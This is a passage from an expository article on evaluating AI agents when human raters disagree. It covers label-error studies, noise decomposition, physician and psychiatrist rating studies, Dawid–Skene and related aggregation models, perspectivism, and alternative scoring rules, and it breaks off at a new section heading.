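Research on text labelling offers the best evidence on how well such checks work. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier work for overlooking that differences between labels include both mistakes and useful information. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by asking for the reasons behind each label and later having raters review those reasons.

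Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked four annotators to read 500 pairs of statements and decide whether the first statement in each pair makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each pair without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepted their own reason. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors.

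One pair of statements concerned the price of newspaper inserts. In the first, the price was as low as 5 or 6 cents, and in the second it was as high as $5. Two annotators answered that the second could be either true or false given the first, which sets no upper limit, and all four annotators later accepted that reasoning. Another annotator had answered "false" because the first statement mentions cents and not dollars, but rejected this reason a few months later. The label "false" counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators still found the reason acceptable.

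Agreement rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the reasons that annotators had written but rejected on review. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of the increase to 0.69 is automatic, because dropping reasons that other annotators reject also drops many of the labels on which they differ. Considerable variation remained after annotators reviewed their own reasons, with each pair still having 1.50 labels on average, down from 1.76.

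An unpopular label was often not an error. In an earlier study, 100 crowd workers had labelled the same pairs. Only 35 of the 100 VariErr labels with the fewest crowd votes were errors, compared with 47 of the 100 labels whose reasons the fewest other annotators approved. So if one engineer in ten recommends waiting, the evaluator should read that engineer's reason before discarding the answer.

The rule for errors also depends on how readily people admit a mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data and found that the tendency to reject one's own reasons varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between items. Used alone, the rule would therefore find the most errors among the most self-critical raters. Other annotators' judgments help correct for this. Of the 153 reasons for "leaves it open" that were rejected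 by either the annotator who wrote them or the other annotators, 92 were rejected only by the others.

Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth or several individual ones. Their model predicts whether a judge will accept a reason from the item, the person who wrote the reason, the judge, and the pairing of writer and judge. If items account for most of the variation, people are probably looking for the same answer and finding it harder for some items. If writers and pairings account for most of it, people probably hold different standards.

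In the VariErr data, the variances were 0.94 for items, 0.02 for writers, 1.16 for judges and 0.23 for pairings. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but these figures give that conclusion mixed support. The variance for items was about four times that for pairings. The large variance for judges comes from just four people and may mean only that some people approve reasons more easily. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may accept each other's reasons because they had the same training or share a bad habit.

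Lasting differences between raters are easier to see over many answers than in one. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to identify which of the four VariErr annotators had written a label and its reason. It was right 57% of the time from a single answer and 96% of the time from 50 answers combined, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the program could also pick up writing habits, such as long sentences or frequent use of "might", so a recognisable rater does not necessarily have a different standard.

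Reasons take a long time to collect and review. Each VariErr annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models both to write reasons for practically every possible label and to rate them. The two larger models gave their own reasons average scores of 0.85 and 0.83 out of 1 when rating them one at a time, but 0.65 and 0.73 when they saw the competing reasons together. Dropping the low-scoring reasons generally brought the mix of labels closer to that of the 100 crowd workers, although a crowd can be wrong too.

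If a model can write a plausible reason for any label, a plausible reason is weak evidence that the label is defensible. For agent recommendations, the reason for an action should come from a rater who chose that action, and reviewers should see it beside the reasons for the alternatives.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Researchers can also use repeated ratings to measure how much each source of disagreement contributes. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named these sources in their 2021 book *Noise*, and Dlugos and colleagues summarise the definitions. *Level noise* is variation in how strict raters are on average. *Pattern noise* is variation in how raters respond to particular cases. It includes *stable pattern noise*, which recurs when a rater sees the case again, and *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue.

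Calling variation "noise" implies that it is unwanted. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that bias is the average of people's errors and noise is the variability of those errors. But if two engineers recommend different actions because their companies have different priorities, there may be no error on either side. The statistics still apply, but stable pattern noise may then be legitimate disagreement.

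Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, divides the variance of the ratings among these sources:

Total variance = *V*<sub>item</sub> + *V*<sub>rater</sub> + *V*<sub>item × rater</sub> + *V*<sub>occasion</sub>

The first term reflects real differences between items. The others correspond to level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. The last term also includes any other variation that the design cannot separate from occasion noise.

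Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, rate how good a rollback would be in each of four outages, on a scale from 0 to 10. They rate the same outages again a month later.

| Outage | Ana, first round | Ana, second round | Ben, first round | Ben, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Ana's average is 6 and Ben's is 4, so Ben is stricter. Their averages match on outages 2 and 4, but Ana's is four points higher on outages 1 and 3. Perhaps those two involved payment records, which Ben is reluctant to put at risk. Both engineers also changed their scores by two points on every outage between the rounds.

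The calculation starts with a mean square for each source, which is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of differences that are free to vary:

- **Occasions:** Each of the 16 ratings is 1 point from that engineer's average for that outage. The squares add up to 16. There are eight pairs of ratings, so the mean square is 16/8 = 2.00.
- **Items and raters together:** Ana's average is 1 point above the overall average of 5, and outage 1 averages 7, so she would be expected to give it 8. Her average for it is 9, a difference of 1. All eight combinations of engineer and outage differ by 1 in this way. With two ratings in each, the mean square is (2 × 8)/3 = 5.33.
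- **Raters:** Each engineer's average is 1 point from the overall average and covers eight ratings, which gives (8 × 2)/1 = 16.00.
- **Items:** Each outage's average is 2 points from the overall average and covers four ratings, which gives (4 × 16)/3 = 21.33.

Every mean square except the one for occasions also contains some of the finer variation. The evaluator subtracts that part and divides the remainder by the number of ratings in each average. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the full method.

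| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between outages | (21.33 − 5.33) / 4 = 4.00 | 44% |
| Level noise | (16.00 − 5.33) / 8 = 1.33 | 15% |
| Stable pattern noise | (5.33 − 2.00) / 2 = 1.67 | 19% |
| Occasion noise | 2.00 | 22% |

With only one round, the evaluator could not have separated the last two rows. Either round alone gives a combined figure of 5.33, or 62% of that round's total variance, and the evaluator could not tell whether Ben has a lasting objection or was having a bad day. Eight ratings are also too few for a precise estimate, as the gap between 62% and the 41% from both rounds shows.

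The split also shows where another rating would help most. A single rating of an outage has an error variance of 5.00, the sum of the three kinds of noise. Averaging two ratings from the same engineer reduces only the occasion noise, so the total falls to 4.00. Averaging one rating from each of two engineers halves all three kinds, so the total falls to 2.50.

The variances cannot show whether Ben's caution is justified, so the evaluator still has to ask him for his reason. He may know a rule about payment records that Ana doesn't, or he may be remembering a fault that somebody fixed years ago.

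### Physicians who were about equally strict

The largest study of this kind, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), suggests that it matters little which expert does the rating. It uses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. Each judgment is a yes or no on whether a response met a written criterion. The study divides the variance of these judgments among physicians, criteria and everything else.

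| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The 2.4% is level noise. Physicians passed responses at similar rates, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of individual cases.

Disagreement also accounts for only part of the 81.8%. The model has no separate term for the case (one response judged on one criterion), so the residual includes ordinary differences between good and bad responses. Their size can be roughly estimated from how often two raters differ, because for yes-or-no answers the variance within a case is half that rate. Pairs of physicians differed about 22% of the time, which gives 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the physicians' share, about 0.04 of the 0.15 in the residual,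 or just over a quarter, must come from real differences between cases.

The rest combines stable pattern noise and occasion noise, which can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas think occasion noise could account for 20 to 40% of this residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. That was a different task, so the true share could lie well outside this range.

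Physicians may also differ in how strictly they apply particular criteria, which the 2.4% for general strictness doesn't capture. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, the criteria's share of the variance fell by half. If the lost half reflects these differences, they account for about 8% of the variance, more than three times the figure for general strictness.

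To look for causes, Borgohain and Mariathas used labels for 8,526 of the cases, which physicians had assigned in a separate consensus process.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The figure of 2.55 covers both missing context and ambiguous phrasing. In a separate comparison of 3,230 cases, insufficient context alone was associated with 1.56 times the odds of disagreement. This fits the advice to look for missing facts first, but the evidence is limited. The three categories explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No one gave the physicians the missing details and asked them to judge again, so conversations with gaps may have been harder to judge for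 other reasons.

The result for genuine ambiguity may not hold for treatment recommendations, because the physicians judged only whether a response met a criterion. Two doctors may prefer different treatments and still agree that a response explained the uncertainty well. They could disagree much more in the same cases if the agent had to recommend one treatment.

### Psychiatrists with different standards

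The mental health experts described earlier seem to show the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response states the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Pooling all eight qualities gave 0.269, so about 27% of the variance reflected differences in what the psychiatrists were rating. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gave a similar figure, about a quarter, for performance reviews at work.

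The differences were consistent. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. On boundaries, A averaged 3.82, while C, who gave almost every response a 2, averaged 2.13.

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought that a safe but cold response could drive them away. C stressed cultural context. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A required only that it not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help.

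Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that further discussion would not resolve the differences. The dispute over boundaries only partly supports this conclusion. The psychiatrists seem to have applied different rules for what earns a high score, and clearer instructions could have specified one rule. They would then have agreed more often on the score, because anyone can check whether a response identifies itself as coming from an AI. They would still have disagreed about whether such a reminder should be compulsory. An evaluator could ask separately whether a response includes the reminder and whether it should have to, and treat only disagreement on the second question as a difference in values.

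The evidence that C was strict on every scale is also uncertain. Jafari and colleagues state that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later treat high scores on the two harm scales as meaning greater harm. C gave the highest scores on both. If 5 meant safest, C was the most lenient of the three about harm and strict only about other qualities.

Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, and these three are likely to differ more than most because Jafari and colleagues chose them for their varied specialties and theoretical orientations. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so we don't know how consistently each would rate the same response. Jafari and colleagues also do not report asking the psychiatrists whether they found each other's reasons acceptable.

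### How far the two studies conflict

The headline figures from the two studies measure different things. HealthBench's 2.4% is the share of variance due to raters' strictness, so lower is better, while the psychiatrists' intraclass correlation of 0.087 is the share due to real differences between items, so higher is better. By the rough calculation above, if 0.11 of the 0.18 lies within cases, about 39% of HealthBench's variance lies between them, which is the closest equivalent to the intraclass correlation. That is better than the psychiatrists' 9 to 30%, but by much less than the published figures suggest. The comparison is loose because one study used yes-or-no answers and the other a five-point scale.

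The remaining gap could come from the questions as much as from the specialties. HealthBench physicians checked a response against one written criterion at a time, which left little room for a physician's general strictness to affect the judgment. The psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy, and each had to decide how much was enough. No one has asked the same experts both kinds of question about the same responses, so the two studies cannot show whether psychiatrists really disagree more than other doctors.

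## Building a reference: merging the ratings or keeping them apart

Some ratings will still differ after the evaluator has corrected mistakes and supplied missing facts. To score the agent, the evaluator must either merge the ratings into one answer per item or keep them apart. The right choice depends on why the raters disagree.

### Six possible references

The table shows six references an evaluator could build from the ten engineers' answers about the outage. R stands for rolling back, S for restarting and W for waiting.

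| Reference | Result for the outage | What must be true | Cause of disagreement it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | R, with 5 of 10 votes | One answer is right and most raters find it | Occasional slips |
| Adjudication by discussion | Whatever the engineers settle on | One answer is right and discussion reveals it | Overlooked evidence |
| Estimated hidden answer | The action most likely to be right, given each engineer's error rate | One answer is right and raters err independently | Raters of unequal skill |
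| Soft label | R 0.5, W 0.3, S 0.2 | The raters are a fair sample of the people who matter | Differing priorities, if the aim is to report how opinion divides |
| Set of acceptable answers | W and R, if at least half must accept an action | Several actions can be right | Equally good answers |
| Separate references | One for each engineer or company | Each rater or group has its own right answer | Differing priorities, if the agent serves each group separately |

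None of the six can make up for missing information, such as whether the release changed the database format. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes a long line of research on merging ratings from people with different expertise, but finds no crowdsourcing methods for handling disagreement that comes from the item itself.

Majority vote works well when raters make errors independently. If three engineers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is then right 89.6% of the time. Voting doesn't help when all three overlook the same log line.

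Discussion can reveal that log line. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project in which two experts independently checked whether texts were factually consistent, then discussed every case on which they differed. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851, but they were discussing the cases to reach consensus, so the increase doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate. When raters disagree about priorities, they have no right answer to find, as they would in a factual check, so the most senior or most stubborn person may win.

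A set of acceptable answers needs a threshold for the share of engineers who must include an answer. With the engineers' response sets (W 8, R 5, S 2), a threshold of half gives W and R, three quarters gives only W, and one fifth gives all three. A stricter threshold makes sense for actions that are hard to undo.

### Estimating a hidden correct answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together:

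1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional ones. This gives a *confusion matrix* for each rater, which lists how often the rater gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

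For step 3, the probability that answer *c* is correct is proportional to

μ<sub>c</sub> × Π<sub>r</sub> π<sub>r</sub>(*c*, *y<sub>r</sub>*)

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the share of items for which *c* is correct, *y<sub>r</sub>* is rater *r*'s answer, and π<sub>r</sub>(*c*, *y<sub>r</sub>*) is the probability that rater *r* gives that answer when *c* is correct. Π is the product of these probabilities over all raters.

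Suppose half of an agent's rollbacks are acceptable. One engineer judges them correctly 90% of the time, and two others 60% of the time. The first accepts a particular rollback and the other two reject it. The probability that a rollback is acceptable and gets these three ratings is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. The probability that it is unacceptable and gets the same ratings is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. This rollback therefore has a 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 80% chance of being acceptable, even though two of the three engineers rejected it.

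The method has no answer key, so it can estimate each rater's accuracy only from how well their ratings agree with the others'. Over many items, a rater who often matches the consensus gets a high estimate, and a careless one gets a low estimate. The confusion matrix also accounts for strictness. If an engineer rejects many good rollbacks but almost never accepts a bad one, that engineer's acceptance is strong evidence that a rollback is good, while a rejection is weak evidence that it is bad.

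When raters make real mistakes, Dawid–Skene can be much more accurate than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with 12 annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With three ratings per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the correct label 88.2% of the time and majority vote 81.2%. Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points without the two bad annotators. It grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, because majority vote can't correct for that bias.

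The method also needs the same answer options for every item, as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out. An agent's options change with the situation. For example, a rollback makes sense in an outage but not in a refund request. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking a question that applies to every situation, such as whether the recommended action was acceptable.

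### Partial credit from raters' error patterns

Many evaluators who use Dawid–Skene keep only the most likely answer for each item and discard its probability. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities to give partial credit. Its statistical model is otherwise much like Dawid–Skene, with a confusion matrix for each rater and the same alternating steps.

Each response from an agent has a hidden quality level, such as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and the evaluator assigns a value to each level, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. The credit for a response is the average of these values, weighted by the estimated probability of each level. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the credit is 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75. Using only the most likely level would give this response full credit. The agent's score is its average credit over all its responses.

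A ranking of agents shouldn't depend on which raters happened to take part. With majority vote, removing one rater can flip a close item from wrong to right, while a partial-credit score usually changes less. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of six language models' answers. The 65 raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses. When the researchers repeatedly dropped random raters, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.259 with majority vote, 0.223 with Dawid–Skene and 0.197 with partial credit.

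This is a modest improvement. With all the raters included, partial credit ranked the six models in the same order as majority vote, but it changed their scores. Vicuna's score, for example, rose from 0.478 to 0.622. On a much smaller dataset, with two raters and 39 medical summaries, partial credit gave less stable rankings than majority vote (0.587 against 0.503), probably because two raters provide too little data to estimate their error patterns.

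Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations with known correct answers. They write that partial credit consistently beat majority vote, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the mean squared error of the agents' scores, in thousandths.

| Simulation | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ratings per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 9 ratings per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
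| No adversarial raters | 2.02 | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| 40% adversarial raters | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

Partial credit did worse than majority vote with only three ratings per item, a common number in practice. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in every simulation, so on this evidence it is the better choice if each item has one right answer and the evaluator wants accurate scores.

### When the minority is not mistaken

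Both methods treat a rater who regularly departs from the consensus as unreliable. This is a serious problem if the rater is applying a different but defensible standard.

Suppose three engineers from an online shop and two from a bank judge an agent's rollbacks. The bank's engineers reject any rollback that might damage payment records, while the shop's engineers accept that risk. The method starts from the majority vote, which follows the shop's engineers, and then estimates each engineer's accuracy against it. Say it estimates that 60% of rollbacks are acceptable and that the shop's engineers are right 95% of the time. It also estimates that the bank's engineers accept only half of the acceptable rollbacks but correctly reject 95% of the others.

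Now the shop's three engineers accept a rollback that affects payment records, and the bank's two reject it. The figure for "acceptable" is 0.6 × 0.95³ × 0.5² = 0.129, and the figure for "unacceptable" is 0.4 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00005. The probability that the rollback was acceptable is therefore more than 99.9%, even though the engineers split three to two.

Partial credit doesn't help, because the rollback earns more than 0.999. That probability measures uncertainty about a single hidden answer, not how engineers' opinions divide. Adding more engineers in the same proportions would make the result even more lopsided. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that models like theirs could "obscure genuine minority perspectives" if evaluators misapply them.

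*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) measured this effect in a simulation with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Five annotators labeled each of 500 items. Some annotators answered at random part of the time, and on some items the two groups held different true opinions. As the share of those items grew, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related models remained accurate about the majority's opinion but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's.

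The researchers' model, NUTMEG, estimates a separate correct answer for each group. It recovered most of both groups' opinions and was better than MACE, the most similar older model, at telling careful annotators from careless ones. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. An evaluator who used MACE might therefore dismiss good annotators.

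The simulation favours NUTMEG because both assume that everyone in a group shares one true opinion and that the evaluator knows who belongs to which group. Small groups are also hard to measure. If five annotators were randomly assigned to each item and 20% of annotators belonged to a minority, about a third of the items would have no minority annotator. When the groups seldom disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so it treated some careless answers as a group's opinion.

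### Uncertain ground truth in dermatology

An earlier study, *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), instead carried the uncertainty in the reference through to the final score. It evaluated programs that choose among 419 possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. Several dermatologists had examined each case and ranked the conditions they considered possible by likelihood.

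The usual way to merge such lists gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third place, and treats the condition with the most points as the correct answer. In one case, six dermatologists looked at a dark red spot. If tied conditions all get the points for their place, hemangioma (a usually harmless growth of blood vessels) gets 3.5 points and melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) gets 3.33. Hemangioma would be treated as the correct answer, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed hemangioma.

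Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the possible conditions, all compatible with the dermatologists' lists. Hemangioma is the most probable condition in some sets and melanoma in others. A program's accuracy on the case is the share of sets in which the most probable condition is among its three guesses. One program that left out melanoma scored 70%, while another that included both conditions scored 100%.

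In at least a quarter of cases, there was significant doubt about which condition should come first. A program's overall accuracy varied by up to four percentage points depending on which set of probabilities was used as the reference. When a program's top two or three conditions had to match the dermatologists', accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the programs changed.

The evaluator has to decide how much to trust the dermatologists, because more trust makes the 1,000 sets more alike. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so Stutz and colleagues reported results for a range of levels. Their method also can't separate disagreement caused by the dermatologists from disagreement caused by the photograph. The researchers therefore discussed the most doubtful cases with two other dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and little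 of it to mistakes. A method such as Dawid–Skene, which treats disagreement as the result of raters' errors, would suit those cases poorly.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that comparing models against single labels favours those that happen to match the label over those that predict a realistic level of doubt. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) examines how well models' confidence matches reality on about 25,000 skin images. One model's calibration error was 18.7% after a standard adjustment and 9.3% after one designed for ambiguous cases. For a second model, the error fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%. The dermatologists' labels were simulated, and the simulation ignored differences between images of the same condition.

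*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with individual dermatologists by leaving out one dermatologist at a time and scoring both that dermatologist and the model against the remaining two. The same could be done with engineers. But the method requires every rater to judge every case, and after further filtering only 78 cases remained. These were harder than the 240 gradable cases that the filtering removed, so the results may not hold for ordinary cases.

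### The rise of perspectivism

*Perspectivism* is the view that evaluators should keep and use differing ratings instead of merging them into one label. *Beyond Consensus* traces it to a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, "Truth Is a Lie", which questioned whether items labelled by a crowd have a single true answer. In 2022, Barbara Plank argued for treating plausible differences between labels as "human label variation" rather than noise. Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile set out perspectivism as a formal position in 2023.

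In the weaker form of perspectivism, researchers recruit varied raters and take their differences into account, but may still merge the ratings in the end. In the stronger form, they keep the ratings separate throughout training and scoring. An evaluator who publishes every engineer's rating but scores the agent against the majority is following the weaker form.

Keeping the ratings separate can produce better models as well as fairer ones. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to detect hate speech, abusive language, irony and the stance a text takes, with one version of each model trained on majority labels and another on soft labels. The soft-label version came closer to the raters' distribution of answers in all eight comparisons, as expected, since it was trained to predict that distribution. It was also better at predicting the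 majority label in seven of the eight, on a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight. Results on plain accuracy were mixed.

### A competition to predict disagreement

If ratings stay separate, an evaluator needs a way to compare predictions with a whole set of answers. Learning with Disagreements, a competition for AI systems, has tried several. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which had 15 teams and two tasks. One task was to predict each item's soft label, the share of raters who chose each answer, and the other was to predict each individual rater's answer.

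For soft labels with unordered answers, the organisers used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a system predicts that 60% of engineers will choose R and 40% W, but 50% choose R, 30% W and 20% S, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. For rating scales, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also counts how far apart the answers are. If a system predicts that everyone will answer 4, but half the raters answer 5 and the rest answer 4, the distance is 0.5 because half the answers are off by one point. If the raters who answered 5 had answered 1 instead, the distance would be 1.5.

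The organisers scored predictions of individual raters' answers by the share that were wrong or, on rating scales, by the average error as a fraction of the scale's length. The table compares the best system on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. Lower is better on every measure, but the soft-label distances use different scales and can't be compared across all the rows.

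| Dataset | Items | Raters | Soft labels: baseline | Soft labels: best | Individual raters: baseline | Individual raters: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no, nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| VariErr (does one statement follow from another?) | 500 | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

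Systems did best on the two datasets in which the same four people had rated every item and explained their answers. Individual judgments of irony were much harder to predict. For these, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, and it was the only one that did significantly better than the baseline.

The three leading systems predicted each rater's answer and then added up the predictions to get the soft label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), who came second, gave language models ten of a rater's earlier answers and asked them to label a new item as that person would. The models picked up individual habits, such as one rater's frequent use of 0 on the paraphrase scale, but they often predicted that everyone would agree when an item looked simple. In one example, someone reminisces online about coins that went out of use long ago, and another person replies,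 "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic.

A company could use this approach to predict how each of its engineers would judge a new outage, but only for engineers whose earlier ratings it has. Everyone in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the ratings of someone new. The soft labels are also rough. With four raters, the share choosing a label can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and its standard error is 25 percentage points if the wider population is evenly split.

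### Choosing whose judgments count

A majority vote gives the most influence to whichever group supplied the most raters, which often depends on who happened to be recruited. *Jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, has the evaluator choose each group's influence explicitly. As *Beyond Consensus* describes it, a model learns to predict individual raters' votes from the item, the rater's past behaviour and the rater's demographic group. The evaluator then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts how its members would vote.

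Suppose 80% of engineers at online shops would accept a particular rollback, but only 30% of engineers at banks would. In a jury of eight shop engineers and two bank engineers, 70% would accept it on average. With two shop engineers and eight bank engineers, the average would fall to 40%, and the majority would reject it. The right jury depends on who will use the agent, so a company that sells it to banks should use the second jury, or one made up only of bank engineers.

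The same idea works without predictions if the evaluator has enough real ratings from each group and weights those instead. Predicted votes are riskier because a model that has seen few ratings from bank engineers, for example, may give all of them the same stereotyped opinion. The jury will then appear to represent engineers whose opinions nobody collected.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that perspectivism gives mistakes the same weight as considered opinions, and this happened in the competition. Its VariErr labels come from the first round of annotation, so systems earned credit for predicting some labels that the annotators later rejected. This is a good reason to check for mistakes before building the reference, but it doesn't justify merging the labels that remain. A majority vote would have removed some of the errors, but also many unpopular labels that the annotators who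 chose them still defended.

Another objection is that group membership is a poor predictor of an individual's ratings. The team that won the competition found that a rater's earlier answers greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team found nationality and ethnicity useful, so the effect depends on the task and the system. *Beyond Consensus* warns against assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For agents, grouping raters by something closer to the decision is usually better, such as the kind of company they work for or how they have rated similar cases. The evaluator should also check that people within a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. If they don't, a separate reference for the group has little value.

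Some views arguably should not count at all. Raters' racial attitudes, for instance, are linked to how toxic they find posts written in African American English, and few people would want a prejudiced rater's labels kept as a valid perspective. Perspectivism doesn't require keeping them, but it offers no rule for deciding which views to exclude. *Beyond Consensus* found that most research on fairness in this area reports differences between groups without specifying which outcome would be fair. The evaluator has to make that decision and should publish it. In the outage, an evaluator could reasonably exclude any action that breaks a hard constraint, however many engineers favour it. Excluding engineers because they are more cautious than their colleagues would be much harder to defend.

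The most practical objection to keeping the ratings apart is that an agent must still choose one action, but the reference doesn't have to make that choice. An agent can't roll back half of a release when opinion is evenly divided, and one that chose at random in proportion to the votes would match the soft label but be useless to an engineer who needs to know what it will do. If several actions are acceptable, the agent can take any of them. If the answer depends on priorities, somebody with the authority to set them has to choose, and separate references show what each choice would mean.

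An evaluator can tie those references to stated standards instead of people. Thomas and colleagues describe a project that gave each potentially toxic message three labels: one based only on whether it contained offensive words, one based on a more lenient reading, and one based on how the message would come across if a member of the group it mentioned had said it. An evaluator could ask every engineer which action is best if restoring the service matters most, and which is best if protecting payment records matters most. The engineers may well agree on both answers, and each company can then judge the agent by the standard the company has chosen.

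## Scoring the agent and reporting the result

The same ratings can favour different agents, depending on how the score is calculated. In the outage described earlier, counting first choices favours an agent that rolls back the release, while counting acceptable actions favours one that waits for more data.

### Six scores for the same outage

Five of the ten engineers chose rolling back (R) first, three chose waiting (W) and two chose restarting (S). R is acceptable to five of them, W to eight and S to two. The table compares agents that always take the same action in outages like this one with an agent that chooses at random in the same proportions as the engineers' first choices (R 50% of the time, W 30% and S 20%).

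| Score | Always R | Always W | Always S | Copies the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority vote | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Agreement with a random engineer | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| Share of engineers who accept the action | 50% | 80% | 20% | 53% |
| Panel-weighted credit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Distance from the engineers' distribution (lower is better) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
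| Acceptance minus a penalty for danger | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The copying agent's 38% is the probability that it picks the same action as an engineer, which is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2.

For most recommendations, the share of engineers who accept the action is the most useful score. Other scores have narrower uses, and some are easy to exploit.

### One rater at a time

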